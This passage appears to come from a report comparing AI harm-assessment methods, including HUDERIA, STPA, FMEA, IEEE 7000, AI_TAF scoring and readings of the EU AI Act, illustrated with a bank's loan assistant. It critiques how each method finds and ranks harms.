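The first is the context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The team begins with desk research on the assistant's purpose, its data, the degree of human involvement and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors, conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. These can come from where the bank will apply the assistant (a history of discrimination in local lending, for example), how the developers built it (unrepresentative training data) or how the bank will run it (poor staff training).

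Next, the team maps possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and makes a first estimate of how serious and how likely each is. The last step is triage, in which the team can skip the rest of HUDERIA if the effects look insignificant or unlikely, but continues if they look serious. The supporting materials give an example from a heavily regulated sector, a bank's tool for predicting default. The bank can cite its existing regulatory reviews as evidence, but they do not replace the human rights analysis.

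The second part is stakeholder engagement. The team works out who may be affected, paying particular attention to people who face more risk than others, are more vulnerable to the harm, or have little say in how the system works. Team members then do a "positionality reflection", considering how their own backgrounds limit what they are likely to notice. A team of salaried graduates, for example, may not realise that a seasonal worker's income looks irregular on paper. The team then sets objectives for the engagement, chooses a method and carries it out. The April 2026 edition does not yet include the detailed question lists planned for this part.

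In the third part, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm it has identified could occur. It judges how severe each harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether they could recover, and how likely it is. The most valuable questions concern effects that build up. For example, if several banks in a city use the same assistant, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses may face the same error at the next, and no single bank would discover this by studying its own decisions.

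The fourth part is a mitigation plan, which ranks responses from best to worst: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the person's earlier situation, or compensate them. The bank could avoid some harm by letting the assistant recommend only approvals and leaving every possible refusal to an officer. It could reduce harm by making the assistant mark pages it could not process. For people it has already refused, it could reopen the application or pay the extra interest on a more expensive loan they took elsewhere. The plan also covers how people can get a remedy and who is responsible for each action. The team can then revisit the zero questions, and it repeats the process as the system and its surroundings change.

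HUDERIA's weak point is the order of its first two parts. The team does triage with what it already knows before deciding how much to involve the people affected. If desk research misses a harm, the team may judge the system low-risk and never consult the people who could have corrected the mistake. HUDERIA allows users to change the order, so a bank could reasonably speak to a few refused applicants and a debt advice charity before triage.

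That flexibility also has a drawback. Users may apply only some parts of HUDERIA and choose how to combine the estimates. The Council of Europe states that the supporting materials are neither best practice nor minimum standards. As with NIST's framework, readers can learn little from a bank's claim to have used HUDERIA until the bank shows which parts it completed.

### Whom to involve, and what they notice

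*Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework* (Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending NIST's framework with workshops, "living labs" (trials in realistic settings) and continuing dialogues with users. Existing methods provide the estimates of technical risk, and the workshops and dialogues provide the estimates of social risk. Software then recalculates the overall risk and suggests controls, including training and attempts to change behaviour, for human operators to choose from.

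The main difference from HUDERIA is who takes part. Kioskli and colleagues mention sessions with citizens, but the users they usually name are developers, operators, integrators and administrators. At the bank, their approach would mostly bring in loan officers and IT staff, whereas HUDERIA would direct the team towards refused applicants. The bank needs both groups, because officers know that nobody opens the original payslips after three in the afternoon, and applicants know that the refusal letter made no sense to them.

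The bank should be cautious about two features of the proposal. The first is its aim to "optimize human trust" in the system. Applicants are right to distrust an assistant that loses payslips, and the bank should fix the assistant before trying to increase their trust. The second is its plan for anonymous profiles of users, covering traits such as personality and motivation. These might help to explain why one officer questions the assistant more than another, but they could also lead the bank to mistake a staffing problem for a problem of character. Kioskli and colleagues built the framework from the literature and did not test whether its workshops find more harms than a meeting of specialists would.

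*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which risks ordinary people notice. The survey recruited 960 people in the United States in August 2025, and each read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. About half read only about the intended use, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to name something that could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, such as the recipe containing nuts.

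In the first version, about 28 per cent of answers mentioned poor output and 27 per cent mentioned hallucination, meaning output the chatbot had made up. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data, although the researchers had written scenarios around both. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they can see in the output and tend to miss those that begin earlier, in design and data collection.

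The conclusion is plausible, but the survey may exaggerate the gap. Participants were asked for one thing that could go wrong, so their answers show what came to mind first, not which risks they had never heard of. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged thoughts of misuse. The sample was also unusual, since 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Participants who did not use generative AI mentioned data collection more often than users did.

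The most useful finding for a bank planning its interviews is that participants named a wider range of harms when they had a concrete scenario than when they gave a general opinion of AI's impact. They thought of injury in the nut allergy scenario and false beliefs in the trivia quiz scenario, although both involved the same kind of failure. The bank should therefore show people a specific refusal letter and ask what would happen next in their lives. It should also interview people who avoid AI, and leave questions about training data to specialists.

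### Harm taxonomies

The threats found in interviews depend on who attends, so assessors also need a systematic way to search for threats. The quickest method to use is a harm taxonomy, an organised list of harms that others have described.

The largest is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing lists of AI risks and sorted their contents into a single scheme. The current version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. The latest expansion, in December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

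At the bank, the team would check whether each of the 24 subdomains could arise. "Unequal performance across groups" and "compromise of privacy" clearly could. "False or misleading information" covers a summary that leaves out part of someone's income, "overreliance and unsafe use" covers officers who accept that summary, and "lack of transparency" might prompt a question about the refusal letter. The database links each risk to its source, with quotations and page numbers, so the team can look up the original wording. The team should refer to subdomains by name, because two of them are numbered differently in the paper and on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page.

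A bank that relied on a single published list of risks, picked at random, would probably start with large gaps. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered an average of 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7 per cent covered risks from several AI systems interacting.

Even the full repository has gaps that matter to a lender. Slattery and colleagues left out lists specific to one sector or location, so detailed work on credit may be missing. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is or how risks interact, and the number of documents that mention a risk does not measure how often it happens. They have not formally tested whether outside users would classify a new risk in the same way. The most serious gap is that a category does not explain how harm would happen. The repository lists "overreliance", but nothing in it would lead the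 team to the rule that officers must justify only their disagreements.

A language model can also list many possible harms in seconds. Because it was trained on published text, its list will probably share many of the gaps in published taxonomies and is unlikely to include the bank's internal targets unless someone describes them in the prompt. The list is a reasonable supplement when time is short, but the team still has to check each item against the actual workflow.

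### Incident records

Records of past incidents show how harm has come about. Several organisations collect them from news reports, court cases and regulators' decisions. Jiao and colleagues used three such collections to study harm to people under 18. They found 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

After a pilot round, two researchers independently coded each incident and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded one harm to individuals (where the report allowed it), a wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved. The failures fell into four groups.

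| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Behaviour of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common failure was use that broke the norms of its setting (398 incidents). For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The most common harms to individuals concerned dignity and identity (475 incidents, mostly involving sexualised images), followed by psychological harm (409).

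Agreement between the coders was moderate. On a sample of 150 incidents, they scored 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional. The coders had most trouble distinguishing broken norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both failures in each pair belong to the same family, so the totals in the table are probably more reliable than the counts for single failures.

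Public reports may still bias the totals, because a journalist can more easily describe how a school used a detector than why the model failed. This would put more incidents in the first family. The data also do not fully support the study's title. The researchers did not record whether the models involved had passed a safety benchmark, so the incidents cannot show how often a system that passes one is unsafe in practice. They do show that many reported harms arise outside what a test of the model would examine.

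A larger problem is that some harms are never reported as incidents. Jiao and colleagues warn that reports cover sudden, shocking or legally clear events more than harms that build up in private, such as dependence on a chatbot. Several harms in their codebook had no cases, including the stigmatisation of an individual child. This is partly because they could code only one individual harm per incident, but few newspapers would report such a case anyway. Similarly, a loan applicant who is refused without reasons does not know that an assistant lost a payslip, so cannot report it. Incident records are therefore good evidence that a harm can happen, but their absence is only weak evidence that it does not. They also cannot show how often a harm occurs, because nobody counts the uses that went well.

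### A hazard analysis with STPA

Safety engineers look for threats by analysing the particular system. One method they have used in space flight, aviation and nuclear power is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It assumes that harm can arise from the way parts interact, even when no part has broken. Rismani and colleagues describe four steps, which we can work through using the lending assistant as an example.

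In step 1, the team lists the losses that the people concerned could suffer and then the hazards, which are the system conditions that could lead to those losses.

- Loss 1: a person who would repay goes without a loan.
- Loss 2: a person takes on a debt they cannot afford.
- Loss 3: a person loses the chance to contest a decision.
- Hazard A: the bank decides on wrong or incomplete information (losses 1 and 2).
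- Hazard B: a refused applicant cannot find out why, or cannot get a fresh review (losses 1 and 3).

In step 2, the team draws the **control structure**, which shows who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Managers control officers through targets and rules, and see how many files are completed and how many borrowers default. Officers control applications by approving them, refusing them or requesting documents, and receive the assistant's summary. Appeals reviewers can reverse a refusal, and receive the applicant's letter. The provider controls the assistant through updates, and receives the bank's fault reports.

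The drawing shows that managers learn when an approved borrower defaults but never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Because their figures include loss 2 but not loss 1, managers are likely to make the bank stricter over time than it needs to be.

**Step 3** is to identify unsafe control actions. For each action in the drawing, the team asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, do it wrongly, or do it at the wrong time.

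| Who acts | Unsafe action | Type | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Refuses when the summary has left out documented income | Wrong action | A |
| Officer | Does not request a missing document before deciding | No action | A |
| Officer | Approves before the list of the applicant's debts arrives | Wrong time | A |
| Manager | Sets a target that leaves no time to open the documents | Wrong action | A |
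| Appeals reviewer | Upholds a refusal without checking the original file | Wrong action | A, B |
| Bank | Sends the reasons after the deadline for appeal | Wrong time | B |

**Step 4: causes.** The team then asks how each unsafe action could come about. Take the first row, where an officer refuses someone whose second income is missing from the summary. The team might find this chain:

1. The applicant's second payslip is a blurred photograph, and the assistant skips it.
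2. The summary looks the same whether or not the assistant has skipped a page, so the officer has no reason to suspect anything.
3. Checking would take ten minutes, and the officer has 40 files to finish.
4. Disagreeing with the assistant requires a written justification, while agreeing takes one click.
5. When an appeal succeeds, nobody tells the officer, who goes on trusting the summaries.

Only the first cause is a fault in the model, and better image processing would never remove it completely. The others suggest requirements that are easier to meet: the assistant must mark skipped pages, agreeing and disagreeing must take similar effort, and officers must learn the results of appeals. The team would repeat this analysis for every row, and again when the workflow changes.

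STPA also has limits. The whole analysis builds on the losses listed in step 1, so it will leave out anyone the team didn't consider there. The drawing may show the official workflow while staff follow another. The method suits harms that can be traced to a particular decision, but not the slow decline of a district where fewer people get loans each year, because no single action causes it. STPA also doesn't estimate likelihoods, so a thorough team can end up with hundreds of unranked causes.

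### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) ranks possible failures by risk. The team lists what each part or step is supposed to do and how it could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe the effect would be, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

Suppose the bank gives a missing income 8 for severity and 3 for occurrence. It gives 9 for difficulty of detection because the summary looks normal. Multiplying the three scores gives 216. A crash of the assistant scores 2, 5 and 1, because everyone notices it and the officer opens the file by hand. That product is 10, so the missing income rightly comes first.

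The direction of the last scale can change which failure the bank fixes first. In their summary of FMEA, Rismani and colleagues run it from least to most likely to be detected. On that scale the missing income might score 2 and the crash 10. The products would then be 48 and 100, so the bank would fix the crash first. A team that copies the steps from that paper should reverse the scale.

FMEA works well for separate faults but less well for combinations of them. A team can list the officer's check as a step and "accepts a wrong summary" as a failure. But an officer who accepts a wrong summary may be meeting every target the bank has set, and the worksheet doesn't prompt the team to ask who set the target or why. The bank could use STPA for the workflow and FMEA for the assistant's components, where faults are easier to separate and count.

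### What practitioners made of the two methods

Rismani and colleagues introduced both methods to practitioners in the summer of 2022. They interviewed 30 people at six companies (11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers), mostly for about an hour each. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for ten minutes. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

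The researchers concluded that the two methods could usefully structure work that was often improvised. Participants usually began by brainstorming harms and reading about similar technologies, though they had less time to read than they wanted. They had no rigorous way to find social harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. But the researchers expected that either method would be very hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Some ethics reviews were voluntary, and the people who found a risk often had no power to make a product team act on it.

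This evidence covers only first impressions, because nobody in the study completed an STPA or an FMEA. It cannot show whether either method finds more harms than brainstorming. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, and most of them worked at Google, so the participants may have been unusually open to the idea. In an earlier, less encouraging study that Rismani and colleagues cite, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight participants and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems, although they agreed that the field needed some kind of framework. Both studies identify time and incentives as obstacles, which a better worksheet would not remove.

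### Structured ethical questioning with IEEE 7000

Taxonomies, incident records and hazard analysis work best when people already agree on what counts as a loss. IEEE 7000 (2021), a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, helps a team work that out by describing a process for handling ethical concerns during system design. The team studies the setting and the people involved, identifies and ranks the values at stake, and turns the important ones into requirements that engineers can implement and check.

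To identify values, the team uses questions from moral philosophy. Utilitarian ethics is about consequences, so the team asks who would gain and who would lose if every branch used the assistant. Virtue ethics is about character, so the team asks how five years of agreeing with the assistant would change a loan officer's character. Duty ethics is about obligations, so the team asks whether the bank owes a refused applicant a reason even if giving one saves nobody any money.

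The second and third questions can reveal harms the other methods would probably miss. Officers may lose the ability to judge unusual applications so gradually that no incident report will record it. An applicant may also be wronged by getting no explanation, even when the refusal was correct. If the team accepts the lack of an explanation as a loss, it can add it to step 1 of the STPA and trace its causes like those of any other loss.

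The results depend heavily on who answers. Bankers who ask themselves what the bank owes its applicants may reach conclusions that suit the bank, so refused applicants should take part here too. Values are also easy to state vaguely. An engineer can do little with "dignity" until someone turns it into a requirement, for example that every refusal letter must give the main reason and name a person to call.

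Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann examined the questioning step in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study of the effects and shortcomings of using these ethical theories. Such studies can show which values people name when they apply a theory. To show that the questioning protects people, a study would have to track products in use and compare the harm they do with the harm done by similar products designed without the questioning.

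### Putting the methods together

A bank with a few weeks for this work could start with interviews and the ethical questions, because they determine which losses count. It could then apply STPA to the main workflow, and check for anything missing against the taxonomy's 24 subdomains and incident records. The taxonomy comes after the analysis because a team that begins with someone else's categories may stop looking once each has an entry.

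For every threat, the team should write down who could be harmed, the chain of events that leads to the harm, and how the team found the threat. Noting how it was found takes almost no effort. None of the studies above measured how many real threats each method finds, so after a year of complaints and appeals, the bank's own list may be its best evidence of which methods are worth repeating.

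## Scoring how likely and how serious each harm is

A hazard analysis can identify hundreds of possible harms when a team has time to address only a few. Most scoring methods rank the harms by assigning numbers to likelihood and severity and combining them. How a method assigns and combines these numbers can determine which harm ranks first, and social harms tend to rank lower than they should.

The AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework (AI_TAF) is a good method to test because all its scales and a complete example are published. Seralidou, Kioskli, Fotis and Polemi described it in *AI_TAF* (2025), with funding from the EU project FAITH. It adapts ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on information security risks, and adds a score for the people responsible for the system.

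### AI_TAF in six phases

1. **Initialisation.** The assessor records what the system is for, how critical it is, what parts it has, which controls are in place and which team is responsible for each part. The assessor also rates each team's maturity with a questionnaire and, if the organisation has the intelligence to do so, the skill of likely attackers.
2. **Threats.** The assessor lists the threats to each part, using catalogues such as the one from OWASP, a software security foundation. Each threat gets a score for how often it occurs: 5 for twice a year, 4 for once a year, 3 for every two years, 2 for every five and 1 for every ten.
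3. **Impact.** The assessor scores from 1 to 5 how badly the threat would affect each relevant "dimension" of trustworthiness, such as robustness or fairness, and takes the average.
4. **Vulnerability.** The assessor works out what share of the available controls the organisation already has. None gives a 5, and more than 80 per cent gives a 1.
5. **Risk.** The assessor multiplies the three scores, converts the result into a level and adjusts it.
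6. **Risk management.** The assessor proposes technical controls from the catalogues, and training or other measures for the team.

The formula in phase 5 is:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

The risk score ranges from 1 to 125. Scores up to 24 are low, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high, and above 75 very high.

The first adjustment depends on the team's maturity. The risk drops by one level if maturity is medium or better and rises by one if it is low. Lowering the risk for a medium team is generous, because medium is the second-lowest of five grades and *AI_TAF* describes such a team as having "significant gaps". The second adjustment is optional and compares the team with its attackers. The risk rises by one level if the attackers' grade is higher, drops by one if the team's is higher, and stays the same if they match.

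### The shop's chatbot

The example in *AI_TAF* is a small online shop whose chatbot answers customers' questions and processes orders. The owners care about two dimensions, robustness and fairness. One administrator with high maturity runs the chatbot, while past attackers had very high skill. The shop will treat very high risks now, leave high risks until next year and accept the rest.

The paper gives the three component scores in separate tables and combines them in a summary. For some threats, multiplying the component scores gives a different result from the one in the summary.

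| Threat | Threat level | Vulnerability | Impact | Recalculated risk | Risk in the paper's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125, very high | 125, very high |
| Poisoned training data | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60, high | 80, very high |
| Inputs that evade security filters | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40, medium | 24, low |
| Copying of the model | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32, medium | 32, very high |
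| Recovery of private training data | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16, low | 16, low |
| Bias inherited from training data | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20, low | 20, low |
| Overloading with requests | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30, medium | 30, medium |

The summary uses a different vulnerability score for poisoned data (4) and for evasion (3). It also labels a score of 32 "very high", although 32 is medium on the method's scale. These look like slips in the example, so a team that copies it should recalculate the scores.

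A reader could also be unsure where the second adjustment starts. The text presents it as a further refinement, which suggests that it builds on the first, but the formula uses the original risk level. The evasion row confirms the formula. The summary lists that risk as low at first, "very low" after the adjustment for the team, and medium at the end. Medium is one step above low, so the second adjustment starts from the original level and the first one drops out. ("Very low" is not on the method's risk scale, and neither is "substantial", the final level for overloading.)

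The starting point changes the shop's decision on four of the seven threats. If the recalculated column starts from the original levels, skilled attackers raise every risk by one level unless it is already at the highest. The shop then treats manipulated inputs and poisoned data now, and evasion, copying and overloading next year. If the second adjustment built on the first, the two would cancel out. The shop would then treat only manipulated inputs now and poisoned data next year, and accept the rest.

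The shop has no controls against bias and rates its impact at 4, but it accepts the risk either way because the threat score is 1, which means once every ten years. That scale suits attacks and breakdowns, which administrators can count in their logs. But if the chatbot gives worse help to customers who write imperfect English, this happens in every such conversation, and no log records it. A threat score of 5 would make the risk 100, which is very high.

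The adjustment for attackers makes no sense for bias either. It raises the shop's bias risk from low to medium because criminals are skilled, although a model can be biased without anyone attacking it. An organisation facing unskilled attackers could get a lower bias score than one with an identical model facing skilled attackers.

### What multiplication does to the order

The levels on these scales are ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 3 but nobody has established by how much. Multiplying them assumes that a 4 is exactly twice a 2.

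Multiplying likelihood, vulnerability and impact can give very different harms the same score. If vulnerability is 4, a threat that occurs twice a year with negligible impact scores 5 × 4 × 1 = 20, and one that occurs every ten years with the worst possible impact scores 1 × 4 × 5 = 20.

A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on which numbers stand for the levels. Suppose one threat is at the middle level on all three scales, and another is at the top level for threat and vulnerability but the bottom for impact. The table shows their scores with the usual numbers and with numbers that double at each level.

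| | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle level on all three scales | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| Top, top and bottom | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 | 16 × 16 × 1 = 256 |

Both sets of labels put the five levels in the same order, so the assessor's evidence gives no reason to choose one over the other. But the middling threat ranks higher under the first set and far lower under the second. Even when a scale is based on real quantities, its labels may not be proportional to them. On the threat scale, twice a year is twenty times as often as once in ten years, but its score is only five times as high.

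Multiplying the ratings also makes most scores low. Of the 125 possible combinations, 77 are low and only 7 are very high. A single rating of 1 caps the score at 25, so a harm the assessor considers rare can score no higher than medium, even if it has the worst possible impact and no controls.

Seralidou and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They call the score an "ordinal index" for setting priorities and say that a risk of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance. They also keep the three components in the report and advise risk owners to read them alongside the total. This deals with ties, because a reader can see which harm is frequent and which is severe. The labels remain a problem because they can change the order of the risks, which a list of priorities has to get right. Reporting the components also helps little if the organisation acts on the final level alone, as the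 shop does.

One threat ranks above another, however far apart the levels are, if it scores at least as high on all three scales and higher on at least one. In the chatbot example, manipulated inputs rank above everything else, and bias ranks above the recovery of private data. This rule settles 8 of the 21 possible pairs. The order of the other 13 depends on the distance between levels, so the team has to debate it.

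A lookup table is another way to avoid multiplying likelihood by severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table gives the risk level for that combination. Whoever writes the table still has to judge the risk level for each cell, but they can decide openly that a rare disaster ranks above a frequent nuisance.

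### Averages that hide a severe impact

AI_TAF averages the impact scores across dimensions, then multiplies that average by the threat and vulnerability scores. Suppose a hiring tool scores 5 for its impact on fairness and 1 on each of four other dimensions, for an average of 1.8. Even with the maximum scores for threat and vulnerability, the risk is 5 × 5 × 1.8 = 45, which is medium. Using the worst impact score instead of the average would raise the risk to 125.

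Adding dimensions makes this worse. Five more dimensions scored at 1 lower the average to 1.4 and the risk to 35, so an assessor who appears more thorough reports a smaller risk. The wording of the impact scale has a similar effect. A 5 requires severe effects on all dimensions and a 4 requires substantial effects on most of them, so no level suits a threat that severely harms fairness but affects nothing else.

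*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* rates a group of related scenarios by the highest risk level among them, so that the worst ones "are not diluted by averaging". This means one far-fetched scenario can set the result, so the method also shows how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood. Readers can then see whether the top level rests on one scenario or many.

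### Counting controls when few exist

The share of controls in place is a rough measure of vulnerability, even for technical threats. In the chatbot example, the catalogue lists five controls against poisoned data, or six if "use of tools" counts as one. The shop has two of them. That is 40 per cent of five, on the border between vulnerability levels 3 and 4, or 33 per cent of six, which is level 4. Moving from level 3 to level 4 raises the risk score from 60 to 80 and the rating from high to very high.

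For bias, the catalogue lists detection tools, fairness-aware algorithms and more representative data, all of which concern the model or its data. A shop with the first two could claim about two thirds of the controls and a vulnerability score of 2, even if customers who got bad help had no way to reach a person. Adding a complaints line would not improve the score because it isn't in the catalogue.

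Some social harms may have only one catalogued control, so the share of controls in place can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Others may have none, which leaves the share undefined, and AI_TAF gives no rule for this case. For example, if an assessor is worried that lonely customers will come to depend on a chatbot and the catalogue has no control for this, the assessor could enter a 5 because nothing is in place, or drop the threat because there is nothing to count.

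Counting controls also gives each one the same weight. At the benefits office, one rule requiring caseworkers to phone claimants prevented three quarters of the wrongly stopped payments. For social harms, it would be better to estimate how much of the harm the present controls fail to prevent, and to test that estimate on a sample of real cases.

### How severe is an interference with a right?

Severity is easier to score when a harm has a familiar unit, such as days in hospital or money lost, but harms to rights mostly have no such unit. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of professionals who carry out these assessments, found that the difficulty of measuring human rights risks was a particular concern. One participant also worried that assessing rights other than privacy would mean "invading some other team's scope".

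The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a starting point. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, apply their three factors to AI models and add likelihood as a fourth:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it could affect, and whether it falls mainly on particular groups.
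- **Remediability** is how far someone can put the harm right afterwards.

HUDERIA includes similar questions. In the earlier example of the bank's lending assistant, the scope was 684 people a year wrongly left without a loan. Remediability depends on time. Reopening an application after a week may fully repair the harm, but not once the applicant has lost the house they meant to buy.

Raman and colleagues tried their approach on five language models that wrote headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim in September 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected in 13.8 per cent of its headlines, the lowest rate, and Llama 4 Maverick in 24.8 per cent, the highest. But 72.8 per cent of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity, the highest share of the five. The harm was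 less likely with Claude but fell more heavily on Haitians when it happened, and a single total would not have shown this.

The researchers left remediability out of their measurements because it depends on the newsroom, for example on whether an editor checks each headline. A provider therefore can't fully score severity without knowing how the deployer works.

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for very large online platforms, which EU law requires to assess their effects on fundamental rights. Assessors first score the severity, scope, duration and reversibility of the interference with a right. They then score its effects on people's well-being and finances, and whether those effects are reversible. Assessors also record the strength of the evidence separately from the severity, so that a serious harm with weak evidence doesn't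 look like a mild one.

The researchers tried out an earlier version by having a language model play several assessors judging a tool that makes sexualised images of people without their consent. For discrimination, the simulated compliance team gave a 2, the simulated European Commission a 3 and the simulated campaign group a 5. The compliance team also scored financial loss higher than others did, possibly because it counted the platform's losses instead of the users'. The researchers acknowledge that simulated scores cannot show how real assessors behave, but a real team could easily make the same mistake if the form doesn't say whose financial loss to count.

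Ranking different kinds of harm also requires a common measure. The expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used five severity levels across ten areas of harm. Its "substantial" level covers both 1 to 99 casualties and financial losses of 1 million to 100 million dollars. The researchers warn that harms placed at the same level may not be equivalent. At the top level, for instance, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million in their scale.

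*AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids part of the problem by using only the rank order of harms. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. A ranking better reflects what assessors know, but it can still be wrong in particular cases, since most people would rather sprain a wrist than lose their savings.

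Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, suggest assessing harms without numbers, by describing specific scenarios of use, identifying the legal duties and rights involved in each, and weighing conflicting rights by argument. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning they stand until a new fact or a stronger reason overturns them. A bank could use this method for its few most serious harms, where the reasons matter more than the rank. It would be slow for a list of several hundred harms, and the formal model and algorithms that might speed it up are still future work.

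### The severity-first reading of the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the Commission has not published a method for calculating it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, August 2026) argues that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that the choice of meaning can change the result.

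The probability of a harm depends on what counts as the event. Suppose that one in 10,000 conversations with a chatbot harms someone, and the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a year. Its provider could truthfully report either a 0.01 per cent chance that a given conversation does harm or a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one does during the year.

Missing data create a similar choice. If nobody has observed a harm, one way of estimating its probability gives zero, so a provider can benefit from collecting little data. Gasiola and colleagues mention the more cautious option of using the upper end of the range that the data allow. If the shop checked 300 randomly chosen conversations and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 500 conversations a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

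Severity has no common unit, so Gasiola and colleagues prefer to rank uses of AI by how seriously they interfere with rights. Money is a poor measure of lost freedom of expression or damage to democracy, although courts do sometimes award money for violations of rights. An EU court, for example, ordered the European Commission to pay 400 euros to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred.

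The obvious way to combine the two is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ (probability of the harm × severity of the harm)

Multiplying probability by severity can make a very unlikely catastrophe look minor. Suppose one harm has a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, and another has a severity of 10 and a probability of 50 per cent. Their expected risks are 1 and 5, so the milder harm ranks higher. A severity-first approach would set a severity threshold and estimate probability only for harms above it. With a threshold of 100, only the first harm would go forward.

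Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly considers severity before probability. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in each case. Its list of high-risk uses also starts from severe effects. Probability comes in later, under Article 6(3), which lets a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk in practice. Gasiola and colleagues combine this approach with a balancing test that also considers the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

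This is a plausible interpretation of the Act's structure, though no court has to follow it. But if assessors judge the severity of each event separately, they may discard small harms that add up, such as slight damage to the mental health of millions of users. Including scope in the severity score, as the UN principles do, largely solves this.

Gasiola and colleagues warn mainly about "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose whichever interpretation gives them the lowest risk. The incentive is strong because most of the Act's duties do not apply to systems outside the high-risk category. The warning is based on incentives rather than documented cases, but the weaknesses in AI_TAF show how easy risk hacking could be. An organisation could add harmless dimensions to lower an average, choose a short catalogue of controls, or treat an absence of logged incidents as an absence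 of harm. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Fixing the method before anyone has seen a score would also help.

### Adding the workplace to the equation

In December 2025, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, proposed adding "sociotechnical alignment" to the risk equation. The term describes how well the AI system, the people operating it and the organisation work together. Their equation is:

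R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Each set of three terms describes an accident scenario (s), its likelihood (f) and its consequences (c). STA, the alignment score, is above 0 and at most 2. A score below 1 reduces the risk, a score of 1 leaves it unchanged and a score above 1 increases it. To score below 1, an organisation needs a transparent system, competent operators and a sound safety culture, because strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

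Flehmig and colleagues use a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen as their case study. An AI model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that also monitors the model and checks its input data. The second design has fewer missed warnings and therefore a lower risk under the usual equation. The researchers argue that using this equation makes it easy to overlook how the change affects the interaction between operators, technology and organisation.

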